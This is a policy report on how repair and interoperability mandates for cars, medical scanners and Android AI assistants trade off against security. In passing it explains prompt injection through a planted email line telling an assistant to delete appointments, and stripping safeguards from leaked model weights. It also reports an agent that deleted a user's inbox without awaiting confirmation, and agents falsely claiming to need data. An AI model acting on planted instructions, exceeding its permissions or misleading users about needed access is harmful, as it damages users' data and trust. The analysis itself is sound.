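# Right-to-repair and interoperability mandates weighed against security in AI systems

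## What repair and interoperability laws open, and to whom

Right-to-repair laws and interoperability mandates open companies' products to outsiders. A right to repair usually requires makers to give owners and independent repairers the parts, tools, information or data that a repair needs. A weaker form only permits people to get past a software lock. An interoperability mandate requires a company to let other companies' products work with its own through the same functions that its own products use, much as telephone networks have to connect calls from each other's customers. These rules aim mostly to make repairs cheaper and increase competition. But many of the products now run AI software, and some of the rules let outsiders give commands as well as collect information. The rules therefore also affect security, since an opening for a mechanic, a tester or a competitor may also let in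 an attacker.

Most new cars now report their own faults to the manufacturer over the mobile phone network. This is a form of telematics, the wireless exchange of data, and sometimes commands, between a vehicle and its maker's servers. Drivers may then get an alert on their phones, for example about low oil. *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026), a report by three campaigners for repair rights, describes a Lexus alert with a button that reads "contact your Lexus dealer to schedule a maintenance appointment". The manufacturer has the data behind the alert, but Glenn Wilder, who owns the garage Wilder Brothers Tire Pros in North Scituate, Massachusetts, does not. He told the campaigners that the dealer's advantage is getting the customer through the door for the diagnosis, because few people then go elsewhere for a second opinion.

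Massachusetts voters approved the Data Access Law in November 2020. The text published by the Massachusetts Legislature requires cars with telematics to carry an "inter-operable, standardized and open access platform" from model year 2022 onwards. With the owner's consent, Wilder may use that platform to collect the car's data. According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts's official summary of the ballot proposal, a garage with the owner's authorisation could also send commands to the vehicle. Carmakers are still challenging the law in a federal appeals court.

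### Five kinds of access

"Access" can mean collecting data, sending commands, having permission to bypass a lock, using a phone's functions from a rival product, or testing an AI model. People often group these together when they argue about access, but the risks differ a great deal. Security specialists compare them by attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker could try to get into a system or influence it. A house's attack surface includes every door and window, and adding a door enlarges it even if no burglar ever tries that door.

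Reading data is the mildest of these. Chad Bechtel of Precision Tune Auto Care told Wiens and colleagues that his shop would use a car's fault reports to call the customer when the check-engine light comes on, with the parts already on order. An intruder who could read the same data could not control the car, but could learn about its owner. How much the intruder learned would depend on what the data included. Some cars transmit their location and how hard the driver brakes. When the husband of the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill asked the data broker LexisNexis for his file, it contained details of 203 trips. The Massachusetts law opens a narrower set called "mechanical data", which the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Motor Vehicle Telematics System Notice Requirement* defines as information for diagnosis, repair or maintenance from sensors on parts such as the brakes, battery and airbags.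 A garage with lawful access may therefore learn less about a driver than the carmaker already has on its servers.

Sending commands or changing software lets the outsider alter what the machine does. Repairs often need this. A mechanic may have to command a car to release its electronic parking brake, or register a new part to the car. Under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission in July 2026, the tractor maker Deere must let farmers and independent repairers view, clear and refresh fault codes, and restart a machine after an emissions-related shutdown, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026). Viewing a code only reads data, while clearing it or restarting the machine requires a command. An attacker who could send commands might silence a warning that the driver needs, or interfere with a safety function. Where commands travel by telematics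 instead of through a cable under the dashboard, the attacker need not be near the car.

Makers guard against this with authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorisation, which decides what that person may do. Some cars have a secure gateway, a component that blocks diagnostic commands from tools the maker has not authorised. The gateway keeps out intruders, but it also keeps out Wilder unless he signs up on the maker's terms, so whoever controls authorisation has power over the repair trade as well as over security. The Massachusetts law takes that control away from carmakers. They may not require their own authorisation for access to a car's on-board diagnostic system, and any authorisation scheme must be the same for all makes and run by an unaffiliated body.

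Section 1201 of US copyright law bans people from breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including the software inside a tractor or a hospital scanner. Every three years the Librarian of Congress decides on exemptions. In 2024 the Librarian renewed the exemption for vehicle repair and added one that lets owners and those acting for them access, store and share a vehicle's operational data (Auto Care Association, *New Exemption to Digital Millennium Copyright Act Broadens Protection*, 2024). These exemptions protect owners from lawsuits for bypassing the locks, but they don't require manufacturers to provide keys, and a separate ban on selling bypass tools remains in place. The exemptions themselves give attackers almost nothing, since anyone intent on theft or sabotage is already breaking more serious laws. Attackers could benefit indirectly if know-how that spreads among repairers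 reached them.

On phones, interoperability law gives competitors access. Article 6(7) of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires "gatekeepers", very large platforms that stand between businesses and consumers, to share operating-system functions with rivals. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* list 11 functions of Google's Android that rival AI assistants are to have on the same terms as Google's own assistant, Gemini. One is screen automation, which lets an assistant operate other apps in a background window, for instance to order everything on a shopping list. Competitors can then offer assistants that do what Gemini does. An attacker could exploit the same access by persuading people to install a malicious assistant or by tricking a legitimate one.

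The usual way to fool an AI assistant is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the assistant reads and the assistant treats it as an instruction. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a line telling the reader to delete tomorrow's appointments. The assistant may do it, and the more functions it can reach, the more harm such a line can cause. Gemini reads the same email, so the mandate does not create this weakness, but it does increase the number of assistants with deep enough access for the weakness to matter.

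The least familiar kind of access is questioning or inspecting an AI model. Many companies let outsiders question their models through an application programming interface (API), a way for one program to use another. The outsider sends questions and gets answers, while the model stays on the company's servers. Inspection goes deeper, to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or its training data. A tester with API access can look for biased or dangerous answers, and one with the parameters can also study how the model arrives at them. An attacker with API access can search for the same failures to exploit them. An attacker with the parameters could retrain a private copy to drop its safeguards, and the company could not recall that copy.

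### Duty and permission

A duty to provide access gives outsiders a stronger right than a permission to bypass a lock, but it is not automatically more dangerous. Under such duties, a carmaker has to build the platform and Google has to document its functions. Each new interface adds to the attack surface, but the maker designs the access and can build in a proper check. A permission leaves the product unchanged, so outsiders have to find their own way past the lock, perhaps without a manual, and the maker has no reason to make that way safe.

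The state statutes in Faegre Drinker's survey also differ in how much control they leave to the maker. Maryland's law on powered wheelchairs leaves little, requiring the maker to supply software tools that work without an internet connection or the maker's authorisation. Minnesota's electronics law leaves much more, exempting any tool or part whose disclosure would compromise cybersecurity. Maine excludes engine immobilisers and other security electronics from its car law. Kansas and Texas let a maker avoid the duty in a given case by refunding or replacing the product. "Right to repair" can mean any of these, so a security argument against one may not apply to another.

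Repair laws may also open very little if they are not enforced. In August 2026, Bode (2026) reported in Techdirt that he had not yet seen any state enforce one of the new laws. Private parties have begun trying to enforce them. Acme Revival, a company that connects customers with electronics repairers, has sued three firms under Colorado's law, including Toast, which makes restaurant payment terminals. Bode (2026) described these as the first suits of their kind in the state. Any attempt to measure how repair laws have affected security has to account for the possibility that some makers have not yet complied.

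### The main rules

Counts of the US state laws vary. Faegre Drinker found 13 states with a statute in July 2026, while Bode listed eight a month later, leaving out Maine's car law and the wheelchair laws of Maryland and Nevada, among others. Several of the laws are very new. *Navigating the Right to Repair Landscape in 2026* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives 2026 start dates for Washington (1 January), Connecticut (1 July) and Texas (1 September). The Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2700* (2026) covers only equipment that goes on sale from 1 July 2027.

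Maine has a car repair law like that of Massachusetts and has postponed the deadline for its data platform to 1 September 2027, according to *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026). Congress has not passed a comparable law. In May 2026 a House committee advanced a car repair bill, but only after removing the provisions on wireless data.

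The EU Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, covers connected products from cars and tractors to washing machines. Users may obtain the data that their use generates and may have the maker pass it to a third party such as a repairer. Companies designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act cannot be that third party. The Data Act concerns data, so it gives nobody a right to send commands to the product. The Act lets the user and maker agree to restrict access to data if that access would undermine security requirements set by law and so seriously endanger people.

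The Section 1201 exemptions need renewal, and the one for vehicle data lasts until October 2027, according to MEMA, the vehicle suppliers' association that petitioned for it. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the repair exemption for medical devices on 1 September 2026. Google asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the Android decision, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert.

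| Rule | What it opens | To whom | Duty or permission | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state repair laws | Parts, tools and manuals; in some states also software | Owners and independent repairers; most electronics laws exclude cars and medical devices | Duty | 13 states by July 2026 (Faegre Drinker); Kansas starts on 1 July 2027 |
| Massachusetts Data Access Law | Mechanical data, and commands for repair, maintenance and testing | Owners, and garages that owners authorise | Duty | In force; industry appeal undecided on 24 August 2026 (Bigelow and Wilson) |
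| Section 1201 exemptions | Bypassing of locks on vehicles and medical devices for repair, and on vehicle data | Vehicle owners and those acting for them; certain third parties who service medical devices | Permission | Vehicle-data exemption runs to October 2027 (MEMA); court upheld the medical one on 1 September 2026 |
| EU Data Act | Data from connected products | Users, and third parties they choose, except gatekeepers | Duty | Applies since 12 September 2025; duty to design for direct access covers products new to the market after 12 September 2026 |
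| DMA Article 6(7), Android decision | 11 Android functions | Providers of rival AI services, with the user's consent | Duty | Binding since July 2026; most measures due by 1 August 2027, one by 1 August 2028 (European Commission); Google's court action pending |

The Android row does not show that Google may reserve five of the functions, including screen automation, for assistants certified as meeting privacy, security and integrity standards. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary that counts 12 functions where the Commission counts 11, treats this as restoring discretion that the April draft had denied Google. As with the secure gateway in a car, the question is who keeps the list of approved parties.

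### Where AI comes in

Driver assistance systems in cars use AI to brake or steer based on data from cameras and other sensors. After some repairs, a technician has to recalibrate those sensors, which requires command access and often brand-specific equipment. Most of the shops that Wiens and colleagues surveyed did not have it. The survey comes from advocates with a stake in the answer, but a badly calibrated camera can misjudge the road even without an attacker.

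Hospitals use AI to pick out suspicious areas on scans, and some pay outside firms to service the machines. The state electronics laws mostly exclude medical devices, so in the United States these firms rely largely on the Section 1201 exemption, which lets them bypass the lock on a machine's software for diagnosis, maintenance or repair. The exemption does not require the maker to explain any AI component or provide a tool for checking it after a repair.

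On phones, the AI assistant is the product that needs access to someone else's system. The Android decision also lets rival services use the AI models that come with the operating system, including Google's Gemini Nano, on equal terms with Google's own services. This right covers querying a model and using its answers in a product, but not examining how the model works.

None of the rules in the table requires companies to give independent testers access to the large models they offer through APIs. In the 2024 round of Section 1201 exemptions, researchers sought one for "trustworthiness" research, which would have let them probe AI models for bias and discrimination. The Copyright Office refused, the National Law Review reported, because it concluded that the obstacles they described came mainly from third parties' control of online platforms, not from copyright law. An exemption would not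 restore access for a researcher whose account a company had closed.

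## The case that required access makes systems safer

Supporters of access laws argue that a product becomes less secure when only its maker can inspect and repair it. Secure Repairs, a coalition of more than 400 security professionals founded by the journalist Paul Roberts, exists to make this argument. iFixit, which sells repair parts and tools and publishes repair guides, and the consumer campaign group US PIRG also make it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the only one of the four that is not a campaigner, enforces consumer protection and competition law. It reached partly the same view in a 2021 report to Congress.

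Supporters of required access argue roughly that a sound design stays secure when people know how it works, so publishing repair information should do no harm. They add that more of a device's flaws come to light when more people can examine it, and that owners who can repair a device can maintain it after the maker stops supporting it. In their view, because makers earn money from exclusive repair, they should have to prove any claim that a lock is there for security.

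### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist teaching in France, published a set of rules for military ciphers, including one that an army should be able to lose its cipher system to the enemy without coming to harm. Too many soldiers know the system for it to stay secret, so security has to depend on the key, a short secret that the army can change quickly. Engineers now apply the rule far beyond military ciphers. Anyone can read how the encryption behind online banking works, but a customer's session stays private because the keys are secret.

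Secure Repairs (2025) used a version of this idea when it joined a brief to the federal appeals court considering the Massachusetts car law. The coalition argued that there is no security in obscurity and that carmakers who restrict diagnostic data go against mainstream security practice. A car that is safe only as long as mechanics don't know how its diagnostic system works is not very safe, because a determined thief can buy the same model and take it apart.

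Kerckhoffs's principle is advice to designers, though, and it supports less than campaigners sometimes need. If a carmaker relied on secrecy ten years ago, publishing the car's workings now would not make its design sound, and the car may be on the road for another ten years. Mechanics also often need more than a description. To get past a secure gateway they need a credential, which is a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, and the principle gives no reason to hand out keys more widely.

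Secure Repairs responds that good controls are compatible with wide access. Its brief cites federal rules on health records, credit reports and telephone call records, which require companies to check who is asking and keep an audit trail while still letting people have their own data. Those examples involve only reading data, but the Massachusetts law also covers commands to vehicles, so unauthorized access could let someone disable a car's brakes.

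For commands, the campaigners rely mainly on Craig Smith, a vehicle security specialist and Secure Repairs member who testified for the Massachusetts Attorney General in 2021. Smith told the court that the ability to send commands "can be given in a way that preserves security". According to Secure Repairs' *Statement on Ruling Upholding Massachusetts Auto Right to Repair Law*, the carmakers' expert, Bryson Bort, agreed that the companies could build a secure system if they put in the time and resources. Both experts' statements counter the claim that safe access is impossible, but they don't show that required access makes cars safer than they are today.

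### Finding flaws and fixing them

The claim that access improves security depends more on who would use that access. Secure Repairs, a coalition, attributes the risk in connected products to poor software and companies' weak incentives to improve it. By its account, a maker may leave a flaw in place for years if no one else can see it, because fixing old code doesn't bring in sales the way new features do. The coalition argues that shutting out owners and independent repairers barely reduces the risk of attack and leaves flaws unfixed for longer.

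Secure Repairs cites published car hacks. In one, the researcher Sam Curry got into Subaru's connected-car service and could look up the location of millions of vehicles. Subaru has since patched the flaw. Secure Repairs stresses that real-world hacks do not rely on the data that the Massachusetts law opens, so keeping that data closed would not have stopped them. This is a fair point against secrecy, but researchers like Curry found serious flaws without a repair law, which makes it harder to argue that they need one.

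A more basic objection is that repairers are not security researchers. A mechanic who is paid to fix the brakes and notices the car's software behaving oddly will probably clear the code, check that the fault doesn't come back and move on. Few mechanics have the training to recognise a security flaw, and one who did find a flaw might not know whom to tell. A law could therefore give thousands more people access to a system without adding many who look for security flaws.

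Campaigners have spent more effort answering the charge that repairers are dangerous than the charge that they are no use as testers, but their arguments contain a reply to the second. Roberts says that locking down tools and information makes it harder for independent professionals "to fix vulnerabilities, maintain devices, and keep systems secure". On this view, repairers can improve security without finding flaws themselves, because a maker's patch protects only the devices on which someone has installed it. A repair shop with the right software can install the patch during another job. Without the software, the shop sends the car away, and the owner might not take it to a dealer.

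Another reply is that researchers can use whatever manuals and tools the law makes available to mechanics. Smith, who wrote the *Car Hacker's Handbook*, is involved in both security research and repair. This reply is plausible, but nobody has counted the flaws that people found using access a repair law gave them. There may be few, since some of the laws have hardly been enforced.

The reply about patches is the better of the two because it holds even if no mechanic ever reports a flaw. But it works only if the law covers the maker's software updates as well as its spare parts. It also barely applies to an AI model that stays on a company's servers, because outsiders may find faults in it but only the company can fix them.

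Wiens, iFixit's chief executive, has pointed to a different drawback of closed systems. Some car insurers give drivers a small device with its own mobile modem, which plugs into the diagnostic port under the dashboard. In a letter to the US Copyright Office, Wiens wrote that these devices would be unnecessary if insurers could get the car's wireless data. Each device adds to the car's attack surface by giving it another wireless connection, from another company. People who need locked data may find a workaround that is less secure than an official channel would have been. It is unclear how many drivers would unplug their devices if that channel existed.

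### After the maker's support ends

Most connected products, such as phones and thermostats, keep working after their makers stop issuing patches, and any flaw found later goes unfixed. Secure Repairs contrasts products that owners can maintain with what it calls "disposable tech", and the FTC noted in its report that easier repair could put more old laptops back into use.

Repair access helps here up to a point. An owner with the right tools can replace a failed part, reinstall the last official software or, if the lock allows it, install different software. But the statutes mostly require makers to share the tools, parts and updates they already have, and they don't require anyone to write a new patch. If repair keeps an unpatched device connected for five more years, it may benefit the owner but make the owner's network less safe. The Computing Technology Industry Association (CompTIA),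 a trade group that opposed repair mandates, told the FTC that a compromised device can harm everyone who shares its network. That risk applies as much to abandoned devices as to badly repaired ones.

Permission to bypass a lock is more useful at this stage than it is early on. A duty to supply tools is useless once the company has gone bankrupt, but an owner with permission can still make repairs or find a volunteer project that has written replacement software. In the US, however, the exemptions that grant this permission are temporary, so they last only if someone continues to request them.

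### The makers' commercial interest

In their *Petition for Rulemaking* (2023), PIRG and iFixit asked the FTC to write rules on repair. They argued that manufacturers use special tools, software locks and withheld information to force customers towards approved shops and parts. A manufacturer that does this gains from a lock whether or not the lock stops attackers, so they want evidence before they accept security as the reason for it.

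Supporters of required access cite secure gateways as their main example. In a January 2026 email, U.S. PIRG wrote that these gateways were once limited to high-security functions and now affect oil changes and brake replacements. If that is right, the change is hard to explain by security alone, because a thief gains nothing from resetting an oil-change reminder.

In *Closing Shop*, a November 2026 report, Wiens and colleagues try to measure what such locks cost. They work for iFixit, US PIRG Education Fund and FULU, which all campaign for repair laws, and they address their recommendations to legislators. They surveyed independent repair shops across the United States, checked manufacturers' software prices, read the contracts that mechanics have to accept and mapped Nissan's entire dealer network. They used the results to model the time and money that repairs take.

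In the survey, 88% of the mechanics said they had turned away at least one repair in the past year because they could not get or afford the software. About one in five repairs at independent shops needs the manufacturer's software, and the median mechanic estimated spending 1.25 hours on those jobs buying, downloading, logging in and waiting. Wiens and colleagues scale this up to 83 million hours a year, the working time of 42,000 technicians. At the $140 hourly rate they used, reported in TechSpot's *Tech-packed cars are driving up repair bills and insurance costs* (2026), the total is about $12 billion.

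The total is less certain than it looks. The times are mechanics' own estimates, and a national total should be calculated from the mean time per job, which can differ a good deal from the median. Some of the waiting may also cost the shop nothing, if the mechanic works on another car while a file downloads.

It is also unclear how well the mechanics in the survey represent the trade. In a March 2026 post on a mechanics' forum, *Right to Repair Survey*, Ferraina (2026) said a young man had come into the shop with a survey about repair problems, and shared the address of a PIRG web page where other members could fill it in. Ferraina, who owns a tyre shop in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had few complaints but barely works on German cars any more because reprogramming them takes so long. It is not clear whether this was the survey behind *Closing Shop*, but if it was, shops with a grievance had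 more reason than others to answer.

Other surveys support the general picture but give smaller numbers. The Auto Care Association (2024), a trade group that also wants repair laws, had Hanover Research survey 407 people who work at independent shops, with a margin of error of 5%. The survey estimated that limits on vehicle data cost $3.1 billion a year. This figure doesn't contradict the estimate for time lost to software, because they measure different things. The US Government Accountability Office, which has no side in the dispute, found that independent repair is still widely available, according to 404 Media's *The Car Repair Apocalypse Could Soon Be Upon Us*. But nine of the 14 independent shops it interviewed described limits on the data they could get.

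These surveys are evidence that independent shops lose work because of locks, which gives carmakers and dealers a reason to favor locks. The surveys do not measure security. A lock can both earn money and keep out thieves, so the motive alone does not show that the security claim is false.

Wiens and colleagues want legislators to stop carmakers from requiring secure gateways for regular repairs. They also ask for owner control of wireless data, a right for owners to repair anything on their car, free service information and basic diagnostic software, and a price cap on other software of $100 a month or $1,000 a year per car. "Regular" repairs are difficult to define, however. TechSpot describes a case from the report in which a Ford Ranger Raptor owner replaced a faulty anti-lock brake module and bought Ford's diagnostic software and an adapter. The software then required professional security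 credentials to reset the anti-theft system, and without the reset the truck would not start or would cut out when shifted into drive. Replacing a brake module is an ordinary repair, but here it involved resetting the anti-theft system, which a thief would also want to do.

### What the FTC asked for and what it found

Congress directed the FTC to report on how manufacturers, particularly makers of phones and cars, limit repair. The agency held a workshop in July 2019, invited comments and asked for empirical research, including data on "the risks posed by repairs made by consumers or independent repair shops". It also asked manufacturers, in writing and in meetings, what liability they faced after faulty repairs by others. The commissioners voted 4–0 to authorise the resulting report, according to *FTC Report Slams OEM Restrictions on Repair* in Fight to Repair, a newsletter that favours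 repair laws.

The FTC's *Nixing the Fix* (2021) describes the security harms that companies said independent repair could cause. Microsoft warned that a device handed to an independent shop may hold the customer's photographs, passwords and financial records, and that a repairer could damage the hardware that checks the device's integrity at startup. CompTIA said that many remote diagnostic tools open up the whole device, including its files. The National Association of Manufacturers added that repairers might accidentally disable security features or stop a device from accepting updates.

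The FTC found "no empirical evidence" that independent repair shops are more or less likely than authorised ones to compromise or misuse customer data. Manufacturers also sent no data on liability, and their only documented case on physical safety was a phone that overheated on an Australian flight in 2011, after an unauthorised repairer had probably left a screw in the battery bay. The FTC concluded that there was "scant evidence" for manufacturers' justifications of repair restrictions in general.

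iFixit called this a refutation of false claims. The FTC's wording is more careful, since "more or less likely" means that it had no data showing independent shops to be as careful as dealers either. Unproven is enough for the campaigners' argument about the burden of proof, which only asks makers to back up what they say. It is not enough for the broader claim that access makes products safer.

The FTC went further, writing that the record supports arguments that independent shops, given the right parts and information, would be as capable of minimising security risks as authorised ones. Makers could give outsiders the same tools they give their own service networks, and would then have more confidence in outside repairs. The FTC also accepted that access to certain embedded software could introduce new risks, but answered in part that the advocates sought only diagnostics and software patches.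 The Massachusetts law goes beyond that because it also covers commands.

The FTC was also comparing one kind of repairer with another. An honest mechanic may well be as trustworthy as an honest dealer, but a survey of how repair shops behave would not detect an attacker who steals the mechanic's login or breaks into the system that checks it.

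## The case that required access makes systems easier to attack

Opponents of access laws can argue that access creates risk even when mechanics are honest, because a careless employee can leave a mechanic's login open on a shared computer. Carmakers, car dealers, Apple, Google and makers of medical scanners all make arguments like this. The scanner makers, whose trade association fought the Section 1201 repair exemption in court, also complain that independent service firms escape the safety regulation that binds manufacturers.

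### More keys to steal

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members make nearly 99% of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States, began the lawsuit over the Massachusetts Data Access Law with its *Complaint* (2020). The Alliance said independent garages could already get everything they needed for repairs through the port under the dashboard. Carmakers controlled access to everything else, including the messages that a car's computers exchange to steer, brake and accelerate.

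The carmakers appealed to the principle of least privilege, under which each user of a system gets only the access their task requires. They argued that letting more people read data and send commands raises the risk of a breach even if the system for checking identities works perfectly. Such a system can confirm that a request comes from a particular garage, but not that the garage's computers are secure. Carmakers can impose security standards on their dealers and suppliers, but the Alliance said the law would leave carmakers unable to impose them on anyone else.

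The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how much the risk would grow. Carmakers already trust thousands of franchised dealerships with this kind of access.

Some outside developers also ask for more access than a narrow task seems to need. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026), a paper for a network of free-market think tanks, cites requests for Wi-Fi history, notification content and the text of every message and email on a user's device. A platform can refuse an excessive request, but an access mandate requires it to justify the refusal.

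### One standard for every maker

A flaw in the common platform that Massachusetts requires could expose every company's cars, rather than only one company's, as happens now. The carmakers said the law would make attacks easier to carry out and to scale up. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, told carmakers in 2023 not to follow the law, warning that an attacker could send dangerous commands to several vehicles at once.

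NHTSA later reversed its position and decided that carmakers could safely share diagnostic data with independent shops, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. The carmakers still declined to comply straight away, saying no compliant method was immediately available. In 2020 they had estimated that an entirely new system would take close to five years, and that standardising it across a maker's models would take many more. A federal judge, Denise Casper, has since ruled against them, according to Autobody News' *Judge Dismisses Automakers' Lawsuit Against Massachusetts Right to Repair Law*.

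As a real example, the carmakers cited Chrysler's 2015 recall of 1.41 million vehicles over a flaw in radio software that could have let outsiders reach some vehicle controls. The recall shows how many vehicles a single flaw can affect, but the flaw was in a system that Chrysler controlled and that no access law had opened.

Năsulea and Năsulea cite the CrowdStrike failure of 2024. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs with the deepest level of access to a computer's operating system, and one faulty update crashed machines around the world. Because this was an accident at a legitimate, vetted company, they expect worse from companies with weaker security. The example also counts against relying on vetting alone, whoever does it.

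In a June 2026 brief, *Congress Should Retain House-Committee Passed "REPAIR Act" Language (H.R. 7389)*, the National Automobile Dealers Association (NADA) urges Congress not to restore the wireless-data provisions that a House committee had dropped. NADA argues that telematics systems connect directly to safety functions such as braking, so opening them to third parties would increase cybersecurity threats and endanger road users, particularly where commercial trucks are involved, a category that includes school buses and cement mixers.

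The brief describes no attack, crash or study to support this claim. The dealers say that supporters of wider access "have failed to demonstrate" that it can be safe, and they back a clause requiring the FTC to report on the subject by 2030. This puts the burden of proof on repair campaigners, who want makers to bear it, and whichever side bears it will usually lose while evidence is this thin.

### Apple's argument about AI

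Apple (2026) made the fullest version of this argument as it applies to AI in May, in its response to the European Commission's draft measures for Android. The measures do not bind Apple, but iOS falls under the same article of the Digital Markets Act, and Apple warned the Commission against applying them to iOS. Some of its objections are now out of date because the final decision in July let Google reserve five functions for certified assistants.

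Apple first argues that AI systems behave unpredictably. A reviewer can test an ordinary app's fixed code against a list of permitted actions, but an AI agent works out its next step as it goes, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do with a permission. Apple cites OpenClaw, an agent that deleted a Meta director's entire email inbox in February 2026 although she had told it to wait for confirmation. No attacker was involved in that case, but prompt injection lets an attacker cause similar damage on purpose, and Apple argues that the damage would spread further if the agent could operate every other app on the phone.

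The platform owner's assistant is also unpredictable, so unpredictability alone does not justify treating rivals differently. Apple responds that outside developers lack an operating system owner's incentive to protect users.

Encryption protects a private message from anyone who intercepts it on the way, but the phone has to decrypt the message to display it. An assistant with permission to read the screen can then read it too, so an attacker who took over the assistant would not need to break the encryption.

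Apple also argues that only the operating system can enforce limits across apps. Phones run each app in a sandbox that keeps it away from other apps' data, so an attacker who takes over a game normally controls only that game. An assistant that can operate other apps has to reach outside its sandbox. If it imitates the user's taps, a banking app may be unable to tell whether a payment came from the user, the assistant or someone controlling the assistant. The bank's developers can secure only their own app, but the operating system can monitor every app.

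Apple supports this with cases of Android malware. In 2022, one trojan, a malicious program disguised as a harmless one, targeted more than 1,000 banking apps by drawing fake screens over the real ones. Criminals did this without help from an interoperability law. The case shows how much attackers want these powers, but not how often they would gain them through a legitimate assistant.

The technical claims about encryption and sandboxes are hard to dispute. They show that the operating system has to enforce the rules, but a regulator could still write those rules.

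### Why consent may not be enough

The draft measures relied heavily on users to decide which apps to trust. Apple objects that people cannot judge permissions that last for months and work in combination. Someone may understand what it means to let an assistant see the screen today, but find it much harder to foresee what the assistant could do once it can also read notifications and operate other apps in the background, while a second assistant holds the same permissions.

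Apple cites a study by Yuhao Wu and colleagues in which 205 people granted permissions to AI agents. None of them chose appropriately for every type of data, and 90% granted more access than they should have. When an agent wrongly claimed that it needed some data, 78.2% accepted the claim. People may take more care with their own bank details than they do in a study, but a dishonest developer could be more persuasive than the researchers' prompts.

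The draft would have made such persuasion easier. According to Apple, developers could have asked for consent inside their own apps and in their own words, and Google would have had to avoid "unnecessary recurring prompts". Users would then have heard the case for access mainly from the company requesting it.

One person's consent can also put other people at risk. An assistant that reads a user's messages reads what friends wrote, and a criminal who takes over the assistant can use the user's account to defraud those friends. Apple compares this to letting a driver decide whether a car should have brakes. The comparison fits the Massachusetts law fairly well, because a car owner who authorises commands also puts other people on the road at risk.

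After the final decision, Google repeated the consent argument in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, by its heads of Android security, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026). They object to the requirement that users be able to bypass certification and give any app restricted features, such as screen automation, because scammers could talk a victim through that step over the phone. They also object that always-on microphone, camera and screen access falls outside the certification scheme. They cite $442 billion in worldwide scam losses in one year, but that figure covers all kinds of fraud and does not isolate any that deep access for assistants might add.

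The consent argument could also apply to decisions that Android and iOS already leave to users, such as which apps may use the camera or see their location. Opponents of the Commission's approach also disagree about the argument. Năsulea and Năsulea want users to have a larger role, with the power to grant a rival assistant system access and revoke it later.

### Who answers for the harm

Manufacturers also object that they would be blamed for the actions of outsiders they did not choose. The carmakers wrote that if a hacker got in through the Massachusetts platform, the manufacturer would face the lawsuits and the damage to its reputation, rather than the state or the parts retailers that campaigned for the law. They feared losing track of who had access to a car. Their complaint gives the hypothetical example of malicious software that disables the brakes a month after a repair, when it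 would be almost impossible to identify the person responsible.

An independent body that approves repairers could keep the same access records, so tracing would not have to depend on the carmaker. Legislators could also make outsiders liable for harm they cause, which would answer the complaint about unfairness but would not stop the attack.

For Android, the draft measures required neutral third parties to do any vetting and to apply it equally to Google. Apple replied that if a harmful app passed, nobody would know whether to hold the certifier, the developer or the platform responsible. It said that taking vetting away from the platform "removes the referee from the pitch". But Google would have a conflict of interest in vetting other assistants, because they compete with Gemini.

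On 16 July 2026, the day of the decision, Google objected in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that outside apps would get powerful permissions without the vetting that phone makers now provide. The short statement refers to "extensive evidence of user harm" but describes none. In it, Google presents the exposure of private searches, under a separate decision on search data, as the greater concern. Sood (2026), in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, reports that when Google went to court, its competition director, Oliver Bethell, warned of "irreversible harm" to privacy, again in reference to search queries.

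Three weeks later Kleidermacher and Liderman demanded more specifically that Google have the last word on approving, suspending and removing assistants, though Google would accept outside assessments. The final decision lets outside certifiers admit an assistant to the restricted features without Google's oversight. Twelve outside experts signed the post in support of closer consultation with security specialists. Several work for companies that test or certify products, so they have relevant expertise but may also have an interest in more certification.

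The European Commission has accepted part of the makers' reasoning elsewhere. Its search decision lets Google assess whether a recipient poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks before sharing anything with it.

### An operating-system agent

Apple proposed that, instead of giving rivals direct access, a trusted agent built into the operating system would handle their requests. Suppose someone asks a rival assistant to move a dinner and tell the guests. The assistant would pass the request to the system's agent, which would open the calendar and return the relevant entry. The agent would then check the proposed change, ask the user to confirm the message and send it. The rival assistant would never have access to the user's other calendar entries or messages.

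Routing rivals' requests through one agent follows the principle of least privilege and would spare developers from building their own tools to control other apps. But the agent would itself be an AI system, so it too could misread a request or follow a planted instruction. Because every rival's requests would pass through it, it would also be the kind of shared point of failure that carmakers warn about, although its owner could repair it in one place.

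The proposal would also leave the platform owner in charge of what rivals can do. Apple offers rivals equal ways to be summoned and an equal place in the user interface, so that they compete on the quality of their AI. It does not offer equal access to data and functions, which is what the Commission mainly wants for Android. If the owner's assistant had to go through the same agent as its rivals, Apple and Google would have a strong reason to make that agent work well.

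### What the makers stand to gain

Everyone making this case would benefit commercially if access were refused. Dealers would keep repair work, and carmakers would keep control of data they are learning to use in their own businesses. The Truth About Cars' *Automotive Alliance Manages to Delay Revised Massachusetts Right to Repair Law* (2020) gives the example of BMW, which was working with Amazon on a system to apply data throughout the company. Rival assistants have had restricted access on Android phones while Google's own have had full access, according to SCL's *European Commission provides binding guidance to Google under DSA* (2026). Apple has been open about its interest, complaining that the draft would give competitors free use of technology that cost billions of dollars to develop.

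The makers point out that their opponents have commercial interests too. The Alliance accused parts retailers of wanting car data for marketing, and the dealers say insurers back wider repair rights to cut the cost of claims.

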